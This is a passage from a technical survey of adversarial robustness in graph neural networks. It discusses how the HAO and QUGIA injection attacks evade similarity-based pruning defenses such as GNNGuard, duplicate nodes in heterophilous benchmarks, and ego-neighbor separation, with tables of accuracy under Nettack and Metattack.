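Which nodes each attack links to its targets may explain much of the difference. On FB100 and Snap Patents, Nettack favored nodes with very few edges, whereas L¹D-RND chooses hubs. The benchmark's GCNs could take the sum or maximum over neighbors instead of the average, and in such a model a hub may pass on much larger values than a node with few links. Ngo and colleagues also suspect that links to high-degree nodes cause much of the damage. In an ablation on Cora, a version of L¹D-RND that only added edges often did at least as much damage as the full version, although that test didn't include a heterophilous graph.

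With a budget of one change, PR-BCD flipped about 70% of the undefended GCN's targets on Squirrel. A test using only Nettack with the same budget would have made the GCN look almost as robust as RUNG, against which all seven attacks had an average success rate of 1.65%.

The highest rate among several attacks is a better guide to robustness than their average, because a real attacker would use the strongest attack available. Weak attacks such as Nettack lower the average without making the model safer. With one change, RUNG's highest rates on Squirrel were 2.67% in evasion and 20.53% in poisoning, and on Chameleon they were 2.27% and 16.40%. The poisoning rates are considerably worse than its averages of 13.63% on Squirrel and 12.32% on Chameleon.

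Even the highest rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because in nearly all of these tests the attacker uses a fixed surrogate and knows nothing about the defense. Ngo and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive attacks aimed at a defense's core mechanism.

### Duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel

Platonov and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chameleon and Squirrel contain many duplicate nodes, which have the same neighbors and the same label. A random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. The model may then classify the test node correctly because it was trained on the other copy, so test accuracy overstates how well the model would do on new nodes.

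The problem is worse when more nodes are in the training set. If a test node has one duplicate, the chance that the duplicate is in the training set is 10% in the benchmark, compared with 50% in an experiment that trains on half of the nodes. With five duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 41% in the benchmark and 97% in the experiment. The benchmark is therefore less affected than studies with larger training sets, but the problem is still present.

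Duplicate nodes could make a model more or less robust. An attack on one node leaves its duplicate intact, so a retrained model still learns from the original neighborhood with the correct label, which may help it resist poisoning. But a model that relies on recognizing exact neighborhoods may fail as soon as one link changes. Duplicates may also make pruning look more harmful than it is, because they favor models that use edges.

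All of the benchmark's results on heterophilous graphs come from these two datasets, including GNNGuard's zero, the low rates of RUNG and GRAND, and the reversal in the attack rankings. The explanation for GNNGuard's zero still holds because it follows from the absence of edges, but the rankings of attacks and defenses need to be confirmed on other graphs. The experiments by Zhu, Ai and colleagues, in which attacks raised homophily on Squirrel and attack edges resembled genuine ones on Chameleon, have the same weakness, as do their comparisons of their own defense, NSPGNN, on these graphs. The results of Zhu and colleagues (2022) on FB100 and Snap Patents don't depend on either dataset.

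### What a test should report

Four figures would be enough to expose most of these problems:

- **Clean accuracy**, measured on all test nodes, shows what the defense costs when there is no attack.
- **Attacked accuracy**, measured on the same nodes for every model, includes the nodes that the model already misclassified. A defense then can't look better by being tested on easier targets.
- **The accuracy of a features-only baseline** shows whether the defended model still gains anything from the graph.
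- **The share of edges deleted**, given separately for genuine edges and attack edges, shows whether the defense can tell them apart.

The next table shows how these figures would change the conclusion about Chameleon. The first row combines the GCN's accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment with FGA's success rate in the benchmark, and the second uses their MLP's accuracy. The third row is an invented example of a useful defense.

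| Model | Targets misclassified | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Genuine edges deleted | Attack edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defense | 62% | 70% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GCN with every edge deleted | 0% | 54% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Useful defense (invented) | 12% | 68% | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Features-only baseline | 0% | 54% | 54% | – | – |

Deleting every edge gives the lowest misclassification rate, but the invented defense has higher accuracy under attack and loses only two points of accuracy on the clean graph. The second row matches the features-only baseline exactly, and a reader could see this immediately if a paper reported both.

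The share of deleted edges is easier to interpret alongside the share of nodes that lose all their edges, since the model can classify those nodes only from their own features. A few hubs can account for a large part of a graph's edges, so a defense might delete only 20% of all edges but leave many low-degree nodes with none. The homophily ratio h also gives hubs the most weight, because it counts every edge equally. Gong and colleagues describe an alternative, node homophily, which computes the share of same-label neighbors for each node and then averages over the nodes.

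## Attacks that keep connected nodes similar

Pruning defenses work only if the attacker doesn't adapt to them, which is premise 4. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Zhang and Zitnik's GNNGuard paper doubted this premise. The reviewer called it "relatively straightforward" to add a term to Metattack's objective that favors edges between nodes with similar representations. An attacker could also change node features to avoid detection, or compute the attack on the defended model instead of an ordinary GCN. The reviewer was inclined to raise the paper's score if GNNGuard withstood an attack of this kind.

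*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applies the first idea to graph injection attacks, which add new nodes. The defenses fail even though most of the tests use homophilous graphs, where the other three premises are most plausible.

### Why injected nodes drift away from their targets

An attacker who adds nodes has more freedom than one who only changes edges. Chen and colleagues prove that, against an undefended linear GNN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on the existing graph with the same budget.

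The proof converts an edge attack into an injection attack. Suppose the edge attack links the target u to a node v from another class. The injection attack instead adds a new node w, links it to both u and v, and gives it features that have the same effect on u as the edge would. With a single GCN layer, these are v's features multiplied by √(3/(d(v) + 2)), where d(v) is v's degree before the attack. If v has three neighbors, the factor is about 0.77. Multiplying features by a positive number doesn't change their cosine similarity to other features, so w starts out exactly as similar to u as v is.

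The attacker can then adjust w's features to do more damage, which causes the drift. Each adjustment moves the features a small step in the direction that most weakens the evidence for u's class. In the theoretical setting, features depend only on class, so this direction leads away from u's features. Therefore, no step increases the similarity between w and u.

The written proof covers two classes, where the result is trivial because nodes from different classes already have a cosine similarity of −1, the lowest possible value. With C classes, the similarity between classes is −1/(C − 1), or about −0.17 for seven classes, so it can still fall. Real graphs provide better evidence. On these, the injection attacks produced a group of nodes far less similar to their neighbors than nodes in the original graph were, while attacks on existing edges changed similarity only slightly.

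### Node-centric homophily and why pruning then works

To measure this damage, Chen and colleagues define node-centric homophily, which compares a node's features with the combined features of its neighbors:

h(u) = cos( x(u), r(u) ), where r(u) = Σ x(j) / √(d(j) · d(u))

The sum runs over u's neighbors j, x(u) is u's feature list, and cos is cosine similarity. For a node with one neighbor, h(u) is the cosine similarity between the two nodes' features. Unlike the homophily ratio h, this measure uses features instead of labels and gives every node its own value.

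Their Theorem 2 explains why pruning stops an injection attack that ignores this measure. The defender deletes every edge whose cosine similarity is at or below the lowest similarity found among the genuine edges. Because w is at most as similar to u as v is, there are three cases:

- Both attack edges are at or below the threshold, and the defender removes both.
- Only the edge to w is at or below it, so the injection attack fails while the edge attack survives.
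- Both are above it. The proof dismisses this case as unlikely, on the grounds that the attacker would go on making w less similar.

In the first two cases, the injection attack does no more damage than the edge attack it came from. An adaptive attacker would aim for the third case, so the theorem describes attackers who don't know about the defense.

The theorem also does not cover clean accuracy. Taken literally, the rule deletes the genuine edges with the lowest similarity. In the theorem's setting, all pairs of nodes from different classes are equally dissimilar, so if the graph has any genuine edges between classes, the rule deletes all of them, which on a heterophilous graph would be most of the edges.

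A related result shows which targets pruning protects best. For a single injected node to mislead the GNN about a target with d neighbors, its similarity to the target must be at most

−α · √(d / (d + 1)) · (τ + βγ)

Here τ is the target's node-centric homophily, γ is the margin by which a features-only model classifies it correctly, and α and β are positive constants. To mislead the GNN about a target with many similar neighbors and clear features, an attacker must inject a very dissimilar node, which is easy to detect. If τ is low, a less dissimilar node is enough. The formula assumes that each neighbor moves the GNN's prediction toward that neighbor's own class, so it applies to unusual nodes in a homophilous graph rather than to heterophilous graphs in general.

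### The harmonious adversarial objective

Chen and colleagues call an attack "homophily unnoticeable" if the distribution of node-centric homophily after the attack stays within a set distance of the original distribution. Enforcing this as a strict rule doesn't work well, because an attacker who optimizes features freely and then discards every edge that breaks the rule may have no edges left. They build the requirement into the attack's objective instead. The harmonious adversarial objective (HAO) is

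attack loss − λ · (average node-centric homophily of the injected nodes)

The attacker minimizes this quantity, so a lower attack loss means more damage, the reverse of the convention in the theorems on heterophily. The weight λ sets how much damage the attacker gives up for similarity, and setting λ = 0 gives the original attack. Their Theorem 3 states that, in the setting of Theorem 2, an attack with HAO does at least as much damage to a pruning defense as the same attack without it.

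A small example shows the trade. Features have two entries, one for machine-learning vocabulary and one for database vocabulary, and a node's score is the first minus the second. A paper counts as machine learning if the average score over it and its neighbors is positive. The target T has features (1, 0) and one genuine neighbor with features (0.8, 0.6), so its average is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. The attacker adds one node, linked only to T, whose feature list has length 1. If the attack loss is the new node's score, HAO minimizes

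(first entry − second entry) − λ · (first entry)

because the new node's similarity to T equals its first entry. The defense deletes edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1, the threshold in GNNGuard's released code.

| λ | New node's features | Similarity to T | New node's score | T's average, no defense | T's average, with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
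| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.24 | −0.73 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With λ = 0, the new node changes T's class if there is no defense, but pruning removes it. With λ = 1.25, HAO produces a node that pruning does not remove but that is too weak to change T's class alone. Two such nodes lower T's average to −0.06, with or without the defense.

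In this example, a strict enough threshold would still protect T, because no node with a similarity above 0.71 has a negative score. This fits the strong reading of premise 1, that similar nodes can't do much harm, but that reading fails once the features include an entry the classifier ignores. Suppose every node has a third entry of 3 that doesn't affect the score. The most damaging node from the first row still scores −1.41, but its similarity to T is now 0.83. Real feature lists probably contain many entries that reveal little about a node's class, so an attacker may not have to give up as much damage as the two-entry example suggests.

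### Results on homophilous graphs

Chen and colleagues tested five injection attacks, each with and without HAO, on six graphs: Cora, Citeseer, two larger citation networks (Arxiv and Aminer), a network of computer products that customers buy together, and a network of Reddit posts. They count 38 defense models, which use six kinds of GNN, most of them combined with extra protections. Three of the 38 are ordinary GNNs with no defense.

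These were black-box evasion attacks. The defender trained on a clean graph without the test nodes, and the attacker didn't know the model's design or parameters. The attacker computed the attack on a three-layer GCN, then used the altered graph against each defense. The attacker therefore knew only that some defenders compare features, which is much less than "adaptive" may suggest.

The next table gives results for ATDGIA, an attack that uses a rule of thumb to choose vulnerable targets. Each figure is the accuracy of the best similarity-based defense against the given attack. The defenses compared are GNNGuard, a faster version of GNNGuard, and RGAT, a network that ignores neighbors below a similarity threshold.

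| Accuracy (%) | Clean | ATDGIA | ATDGIA with HAO | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.74 | 83.07 | 42.18 | 61.75 |
| Citeseer | 74.85 | 74.72 | 61.08 | 65.55 |
| Computers | 93.17 | 86.03 | 80.86 | 84.14 |
| Arxiv | 70.77 | 66.95 | 45.59 | 52.49 |

Without HAO, the defenses did very well and stayed above the features-only baseline on every graph. With HAO they fell below it on every graph, so a defender would have done better to discard the edges. GNNGuard itself fell from 83.07% to 40.46% on Cora. (The paper's main results list the Arxiv figures under ATDGIA, but its appendix lists them under a closely related attack, TDGIA.)

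The other four attacks showed the same pattern on Cora. The best similarity-based defense kept 83% to 84% accuracy without HAO, but 47% to 57% with HAO. When attackers ignored the defense, accuracy was almost the same for every attack, which could easily have made the defense seem robust in general.

The attacker had a large budget on Cora and could add 60 nodes with up to 20 links each, or 1,200 links in a graph with 5,148 edges. But HAO also worked with much smaller budgets when the attacker chose particular targets. On Arxiv, adding 120 nodes, 0.07% of the total, reduced the best similarity-based defense's accuracy on 800 targets from 69.41% to 36.06%. Without HAO, the same attack left it at 69.19%.

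Pruning was still better than no defense. Averaged over all the attacks on Cora, with and without HAO, GNNGuard kept about 65% accuracy, compared with 37% for an undefended GCN. Against the five HAO attacks alone, GNNGuard averaged 44%, well below the features-only baseline, though pruning still forces an attacker to use weaker nodes.

Some defenses held up well on Cora without comparing nodes. The most accurate of the 38 models against ATDGIA with HAO was a GCN that combined layer normalization, which rescales each node's numbers inside the network, with adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered features. Its accuracy was 76.87% with HAO and 76.09% without it, so similarity to the target gave the attacker no advantage against this model, which doesn't check for it.

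### The cost of staying similar

HAO weakens attacks on undefended models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found that a larger λ weakens the attacks further. An attacker who doesn't know whether the model has a defense must therefore decide whether to risk a weaker attack by using HAO.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, measured both sides of the trade-off and proposed an attack, QUGIA, that mostly avoids it. QUGIA queries the model under attack, rather than a surrogate, to learn which features matter. Each injected node starts as a copy of its target and differs from it in only a limited number of features, so the two are similar without a similarity penalty.

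The table gives their results on two versions of Cora, one with binary features and one with continuous features. The attacker added 5% more nodes. The undefended figures are averages over three ordinary GNNs, and the defended figures over the same three similarity-based defenses as before.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | Present/absent features, undefended | Present/absent features, defended | Continuous features, undefended | Continuous features, defended |
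|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDGIA | 89.8 | 98.3 | 84.9 | 98.5 |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 92.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 81.9 |
| QUGIA | 81.5 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 74.2 |

These figures are too high to be ordinary test accuracies, since GNNs usually classify about 85% of Cora correctly. They probably cover only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

HAO weakened the attack by 2.6 percentage points against undefended models on both versions. Against the defenses, it strengthened the attack by 16.6 points with continuous features but only 7.5 with present/absent ones. The contrast was similar for a second attack, AGIA, but much smaller for TDGIA. Liu, Huang and colleagues also compared node similarities before and after an attack and concluded that HAO is less effective on discrete features, probably because it relies on a surrogate model's gradients. Gradients show how to change a feature slightly,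 which is little help if the feature can only be 0 or 1. This gives some protection to graphs whose features are word lists, the kind GCN-Jaccard was designed for.

QUGIA was about as effective against the defended models as against the undefended ones, for both kinds of features, which shows that the protection is limited. But QUGIA needs repeated access to the model's outputs, which a real attacker may not have. This access gives it an advantage over HAO, although Liu, Huang and colleagues helped the surrogate-based attacks by giving each surrogate the same architecture as the model under attack.

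### Injecting real nodes

An attacker may not need a similarity term if the injected nodes are real. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models that detect fake news from retweet patterns. Each graph is a tree of users who shared one news story, and the model classifies the whole tree. The attacker adds users from other trees and can't change their features, which corresponds to making a real account retweet the story.

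Most of the models were graph transformers, in which each node can draw on every other node, not only its neighbors. Some were very fragile. Graphormer's accuracy on celebrity news fell from 98% to 38% with an attack budget of 10% of the edges.

Foth and colleagues then measured node-centric homophily at budgets of 5% and 25% and found no significant shift toward lower values. The larger budget raised homophily for most models on celebrity news. No altered test graph contained values below those in the training graphs, so a defender who cut off every node with unusually low homophily would have caught nothing. Foth and colleagues suggest that homophily rose because it was averaged over more users who already resembled each other, and that this measure doesn't capture the feature differences the models rely on.

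The attack did serious damage without connecting unusually dissimilar nodes, even though it did not try to avoid them. This is evidence against premise 1 as well as premise 4. However, the evidence comes from classifying whole graphs. An attack that must change the class of one particular node may have fewer real nodes to choose from that are both similar and harmful.

### Attacks designed for one defense

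HAO is a general way to evade similarity checks. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead designed a separate attack for each defense, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, its parameters and the data. They first tuned each defense to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, then attacked it by changing edges in Cora-ML and Citeseer.

Similarity-based defenses share a vulnerability to attacks designed around them. Defenses that filter edges usually look for a property that distinguishes clean edges from those added by a single attack, such as Nettack. An attacker can then consider only edges that pass the filter. If a defense adds terms to its training objective, as Pro-GNN does with feature smoothness, the attacker can add the same terms to the attack.

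The three similarity-based defenses took different amounts of work:

- **GCN-Jaccard** took about half an hour to break in a first working version, probably because its rule is fixed before training.
- **GNNGuard** was unusually sensitive to deleted edges. A defense that removes or down-weights edges can't restore a genuine edge that the attacker has removed, and no similarity score is available for an edge that is no longer there.
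- **Pro-GNN** needed several techniques at once. The first attacks worked only if the defender happened to train with the same random seed, so the attacker had to use several models trained with different seeds. The resulting graphs were also particularly effective against other defenses.

The finding about GNNGuard points to a gap in the original argument, which deals mainly with added edges because Nettack and Metattack mostly add them. An attacker who knows that the defense checks every added edge has more reason to delete edges instead.

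To compare results across budgets, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how far each model's accuracy stayed above that of a features-only baseline as the budget grew, stopping where the baseline became better. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the accuracy curve. On average, these scores were about 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN. That average covers all seven defenses in the study, including some that don't use similarity.

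A real attacker is unlikely to know this much about a defense, so the white-box results represent the worst case, in which the defenses offer little protection. The HAO results show that an attacker with far less information can also defeat them.

### What "unnoticeable" would mean under heterophily

Chen and colleagues also ran HAO on Chameleon and Squirrel. The next table again gives the accuracy of the best similarity-based defense, with Cora for comparison. The values of h are the ones they report, which differ slightly from those given earlier.

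| Graph | h (labels) | Average node-centric homophily (features) | Clean (%) | ATDGIA (%) | ATDGIA with HAO (%) | Features only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.59 | 85.74 | 83.07 | 42.18 | 61.75 |
| Chameleon | 0.26 | 0.62 | 61.89 | 61.95 | 36.93 | 50.15 |
| Squirrel | 0.23 | 0.58 | 37.33 | 35.66 | 32.02 | 32.51 |

HAO worked well on Chameleon and had a small effect on Squirrel. The budgets may explain part of the difference, since the attacker could add links equal to 19% of Chameleon's edges but only 2% of Squirrel's. On Squirrel, HAO also made some attacks weaker against defenses that don't compare nodes.

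Chen and colleagues were surprised that HAO worked on these graphs and suggest that GNNs may learn a hidden form of homophily, such as similar patterns of neighboring classes. A simpler explanation, based on their own measurements, is that the graphs are heterophilous only by label, and HAO doesn't use labels. By features, Chameleon and Squirrel are about as homophilous as Cora, and much more so than the computer-products network, which scores 0.31. Both graphs also contain the duplicate nodes described in the previous section.

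On the clean Chameleon graph, the best similarity-based defense used a lenient threshold of 0.05 and beat the features-only baseline by almost 12 points, so it must have kept useful edges. Similarity-based pruning therefore does not have to delete every edge of this graph, as GNNGuard did in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark.

None of these experiments covers a graph whose genuine neighbors have dissimilar features. Liu, Huang and colleagues used only citation networks, as did Mujkanovic and colleagues. On a graph with dissimilar neighbors, the HAO objective would conflict with the definition of "unnoticeable" it is meant to satisfy. The definition requires the attacker to keep the distribution of node-centric homophily close to the original, whereas HAO pushes homophily as high as possible.

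In the small dating network from earlier sections, links join only men (+1) to women (−1), so every genuine node has a node-centric homophily of −1. An injected node that resembles the people it links to has a value of +1, which makes it the most conspicuous node in the graph. Yet a pruning defense would keep its edges and delete all the genuine edges. An attacker who wanted to escape notice would have to make the injected node differ from its neighbors, but one who only wanted to get past the defense would make it resemble them.

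Matching the distribution wouldn't be enough either. In the earlier ring of five classes, each node links only to the two classes beside its own. If nodes in different classes share no features, every genuine edge has a cosine similarity of 0, and so does a false edge to either of the two classes that a node never links to. The false edge leaves node-centric homophily unchanged but breaks the pattern that makes the neighbors informative. On such a graph, an unnoticeable attack would have to preserve which classes link to which, and a defender would have to check that pattern.

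## Separating a node's own features from its neighbors' features

Pruning defenses compare nodes to find harmful edges, so an attacker who knows how the comparison works can choose edges that pass it. Another approach leaves the edges in place and limits how far they can change a prediction. An attack on edges can't alter a node's own features, so a GNN that processes those features separately from the neighbors' average keeps one uncorrupted source of information.

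This design is usually called ego-neighbor separation, where the "ego" is the node itself. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues promoted it in 2020 for heterophilous graphs, without considering attacks. Zhu and colleagues (2022) then tested it as a defense. Under Nettack, the six GNNs they tested with this design and no other protection were all more accurate than a GCN on all five graphs, but none was more accurate than a model that ignored the edges.

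### Four models with separate own features

A GCN layer averages a node with its neighbors, and later layers can't undo the mixing. A layer with ego-neighbor separation has the form

r′(v) = combine( r(v), aggregate of r(u) over v's neighbors )

where the neighbors don't include v itself. Models differ mainly in how they combine the two parts.

GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), places the two lists of numbers end to end (written ‖) and applies a learned matrix to the result:

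r′(v) = σ( W · [ r(v) ‖ average of r(u) ] )

W has separate entries for a node's own features and its neighbors' features, so training can give them different weights or opposite signs. In the small dating network from earlier sections, each man has a value of +1 and his neighbors average −1, while each woman has a value of −1 and her neighbors average +1. GraphSAGE can learn to subtract the neighbors' average from the node's own value, which gives +2 for every man and −2 for every woman.

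H2GCN, which Zhu, Heimann and colleagues designed, first turns each node's features into a shorter list, r₀, without using the edges. Each round then computes one average over a node's neighbors and another over the nodes exactly two steps away. The final classifier receives r₀ and the results of every round side by side, so the node's own features in r₀ are not mixed with its neighbors' features before they reach the classifier.

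The two-step average is included because a node's own class can be more common among nodes two steps away than among its immediate neighbors. If a share h of each node's neighbors has its label and the rest are spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes, the share two steps away is about h² + (1 − h)²/(k − 1). At h = 0.1, this is 82% with two classes but 21% with five, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

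CPGNN comes from Zhu, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks with Heterophily*. It predicts each node's class from features alone, then repeatedly updates all the predictions:

B′ = B₀ + A · B · H

B₀ holds the features-only predictions, B holds the current predictions, and A is the adjacency matrix. H is a small learned table of which classes tend to link to which. In the dating network, with H, a neighbor who appears to be a woman would count as evidence that the node is a man. If every neighbor instead counts as evidence that the node shares the neighbor's class, one layer of CPGNN reduces to a simplified GCN.

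APPNP, which Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, introduced, also starts from a features-only prediction, p(v). At every step it mixes that prediction back in with a fixed weight α:

z′(v) = (1 − α) · (weighted average of z around v) + α · p(v)

Klicpera and colleagues wanted to use information from distant nodes while preserving a node's own features. The term that preserves those features also limits the influence of false neighbors.

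Separation clearly helps on clean heterophilous graphs. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues report accuracies of 72.9% for GraphSAGE and 76.9% for H2GCN on the synthetic citation graphs with h = 0.1, where a GCN reached 37.1%. When they removed parts of H2GCN one at a time on another synthetic graph, removing the node's own features lowered accuracy the most under heterophily. But the MLP reached 74.9% on the same citation graphs, so much of the improvement over the GCN came from recovering what the features alone could provide. The same was true on Texas, a small network of web pages with h = 0.11, where the GCN scored 59.5%, GraphSAGE 82.4% and the MLP 81.9%.

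### A fixed weight on the node's own features

Theorem 3 of Zhu and colleagues (2022) gives a reason to expect robustness as well. It uses the simplified setting of their theorems on effective attacks, in which features depend only on class. The theorem compares a plain average over a node and its neighbors with a layer that gives the node's own features a fixed weight α:

f(v) = α · x(v) + (1 − α) · (average of x(u) over v's neighbors)

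The theorem applies when h is above the chance level of 1/k and α is above 1/(1 + g), where g is the partner's degree. Any single edge change that raises the attack loss then raises it strictly less in the layer with the fixed weight than in the plain average. The proof compares single layers and covers only changes made after training. It also uses the partner's degree to set the plain average's own-feature weight, although in an actual average that weight depends on the target's degree. The example below uses the target's degree.

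Suppose a node with a feature of +1 has four neighbors, three with +1 and one with −1. A positive result means the node is classified correctly, and each attack edge connects it to a node with −1.

| Attack edges | Own weight in plain average | Plain average | Result with own weight fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1/9 | −0.11 | 0.38 |

One attack edge removes 44% of the plain average's margin but only 20% of the margin with the fixed weight. Each new edge also reduces the weight of the node's own feature in the plain average, from 1/5 to 1/6 after one edge and to 1/9 after four. With four attack edges, as many as the node had neighbors, the plain average gives the wrong class. The fixed-weight layer would still classify this node correctly however many edges the attacker added, because the neighbors' half can never fall below −0.5.

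The proof gives the rise in attack loss from one added edge between classes as

(1 − α)(k − 1) / ( d · [k(α + (1 − α)h) − 1] )

with d as the degree. For this node, the formula gives 0.33 for the plain average and 0.17 for α = 1/2. These are somewhat below the actual losses of 0.44 and 0.20 because the proof ignores the dilution of the existing neighbors.

The rise shrinks steadily as α grows and reaches zero at α = 1, where the layer ignores the graph. This doesn't reduce accuracy in the theorem's setting, where a node's features always reveal its class, but real features don't always do so. For example, paper B in the toy citation graph has a feature of −0.2 and two neighbors with +1. With α at 0.5, its result is 0.4, which is correct. With α at 0.9, its result is −0.08, so B is misclassified even without an attack.

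When h is below chance, a node's own features and its neighbors' average shift the result in opposite directions, so combining them with fixed positive weights can cancel the signal. With five classes and h = 0.1, this happens when the node's own weight, α, is 0.11. In a plain average, a node with 20 neighbors has an own weight of about 0.05, so a small increase would weaken the signal, while an increase to 0.5 would strengthen it. GraphSAGE can avoid the problem by learning a negative weight for the neighbors.

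Of the four models, only APPNP closely matches the theorem. GraphSAGE and H2GCN learn how much to rely on a node's own features and on its neighbors' features. CPGNN adds up the neighbors' contributions instead of averaging them, so a node's own prediction has no guaranteed share of the total.

### The comparison under Nettack

Zhu and colleagues compared four groups of models: ordinary models without a defense, GNNs with an existing defense, GNNs with ego-neighbor separation only, and GNNs with both. The defenses include GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, SVD filtering (called GCN-SVD when combined with a GCN), and SMGDC, which spreads edges over a wider neighborhood and then replaces the average over neighbors with one less sensitive to outliers. GPR-GNN and FAGCN, which also give a node's own features a separate path, learn how to weight information from the rest of the graph.

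Nettack could change as many edges as each target had neighbors, about 77 on average in FB100. Each graph had three sets of 60 random targets, including nodes that a GCN misclassified before the attack. The table gives accuracy on the targets after poisoning, with clean accuracy in parentheses. A dash means the model ran out of memory.

| Group | Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | FB100 | Snap Patents |
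|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | GCN | 18.3 (82.8) | 20.6 (72.8) | 5.6 (85.0) | 0.0 (56.1) | 2.2 (30.6) |
| No defense | GAT | 13.9 (84.4) | 8.9 (70.0) | 7.2 (83.3) | 0.6 (60.6) | 3.9 (30.6) |
| No defense | MLP | 64.4 (64.4) | 70.6 (70.6) | 86.1 (86.1) | 57.8 (57.8) | 30.0 (30.0) |
| Defense | GNNGuard | 58.3 (77.2) | 59.4 (67.8) | 73.9 (82.8) | 0.6 (67.2) | 9.4 (28.3) |
| Defense | Pro-GNN | 48.9 (79.4) | 32.8 (67.2) | – | 33.9 (51.1) | 17.8 (27.2) |
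| Defense | GCN-SVD | 53.3 (75.6) | 28.9 (59.4) | – | 41.7 (50.6) | 25.0 (27.8) |
| Defense | GCN-SMGDC | 40.0 (77.8) | 33.9 (62.2) | – | 16.7 (51.1) | 20.6 (28.3) |
| Separation | H2GCN | 38.9 (82.8) | 27.2 (69.4) | 44.4 (87.8) | 27.8 (60.6) | 12.8 (30.0) |
| Separation | GraphSAGE | 36.7 (82.2) | 31.7 (70.6) | 33.3 (84.4) | 33.9 (60.0) | 16.7 (24.4) |
| Separation | CPGNN | 47.2 (81.7) | 40.6 (73.3) | 60.0 (82.8) | 49.4 (66.1) | 21.7 (28.9) |
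| Separation | APPNP | 58.3 (72.2) | 56.1 (68.3) | 79.4 (86.7) | 36.7 (58.9) | 25.0 (28.3) |
| Separation | GPR-GNN | 21.7 (82.2) | 24.4 (67.8) | 13.9 (85.6) | 2.8 (56.7) | 4.4 (27.8) |
| Separation | FAGCN | 26.1 (83.3) | 25.6 (70.6) | 27.8 (86.7) | 6.1 (58.3) | 8.3 (29.4) |
| Both | H2GCN-SVD | 70.0 (74.4) | 65.0 (70.0) | 86.1 (87.2) | 59.4 (61.7) | 28.9 (30.6) |
| Both | GraphSAGE-SVD | 71.7 (77.2) | 67.8 (70.0) | 81.1 (84.4) | 60.0 (60.0) | 26.7 (27.2) |
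| Both | H2GCN-SMGDC | 59.4 (77.2) | 43.3 (67.2) | – | 47.2 (61.7) | 22.2 (30.6) |
| Both | GraphSAGE-SMGDC | 56.7 (78.3) | 46.7 (67.8) | – | 47.2 (59.4) | 20.6 (29.4) |

On Cora, H2GCN and GraphSAGE were about twice as accurate as the GCN, and APPNP did as well as GNNGuard. GraphSAGE-SVD did much better than GraphSAGE or GCN-SVD. On FB100, where the GCN and GNNGuard misclassified almost every target, GraphSAGE-SVD lost no accuracy.

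GPR-GNN and FAGCN are important exceptions. Both have ego-neighbor separation, yet they nearly collapsed on FB100, and GPR-GNN was only three points better than a GCN on Cora. A separate path for a node's own features is therefore not enough if the model learns to give it little weight. GPR-GNN is close to APPNP with learnable weights. Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.9 in both, but in GPR-GNN this is only a starting point that training can change. APPNP, whose weight stays fixed, did far better on every graph.

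The MLP, which uses only node features, beat every GNN on Citeseer and Snap Patents and tied with the best on Pubmed. On FB100, GraphSAGE-SVD led the MLP by four of the 180 targets. Cora is the only graph where a GNN clearly beat the MLP, and both GNNs that did so combined separation with SVD filtering.

When the attack came after training, most results were similar or somewhat better, but CPGNN's accuracy on FB100 was only 15.6%, compared with 49.4% under poisoning. (GNNGuard and Pro-GNN have no evasion results because Zhu and colleagues regard them as defenses against poisoning only.)

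### The comparison under Metattack

Metattack could change 20% of a graph's edges. These figures cover all test nodes, again with clean accuracy in parentheses. Metattack ran out of memory on Pubmed.

| Group | Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | GCN | 32.0 (83.1) | 49.4 (75.3) | 52.6 (54.2) | 24.4 (26.7) |
| No defense | GAT | 41.7 (83.7) | 48.4 (73.4) | 50.4 (61.7) | 25.0 (27.3) |
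| No defense | MLP | 64.6 (64.6) | 67.7 (67.7) | 56.6 (56.6) | 26.3 (26.3) |
| Defense | GNNGuard | 74.2 (80.2) | 68.1 (72.6) | 60.9 (65.7) | 23.8 (26.5) |
| Defense | Pro-GNN | 45.1 (81.3) | 46.6 (71.8) | 53.4 (49.8) | 24.8 (27.5) |
| Defense | GCN-SVD | 47.8 (76.6) | 51.2 (66.9) | 55.0 (55.5) | 25.3 (26.6) |
| Defense | GCN-SMGDC | 29.7 (77.3) | 55.0 (72.3) | 50.8 (52.0) | 24.7 (26.1) |
| Separation | H2GCN | 57.8 (83.9) | 54.3 (75.3) | 54.8 (57.0) | 25.3 (27.5) |
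| Separation | GraphSAGE | 54.7 (82.2) | 59.7 (74.6) | 54.7 (56.6) | 24.1 (27.2) |
| Separation | CPGNN | 74.6 (80.7) | 68.1 (74.9) | 61.6 (60.2) | 26.8 (27.1) |
| Separation | APPNP | 62.6 (72.9) | 49.7 (69.6) | 57.8 (57.9) | 27.8 (27.4) |
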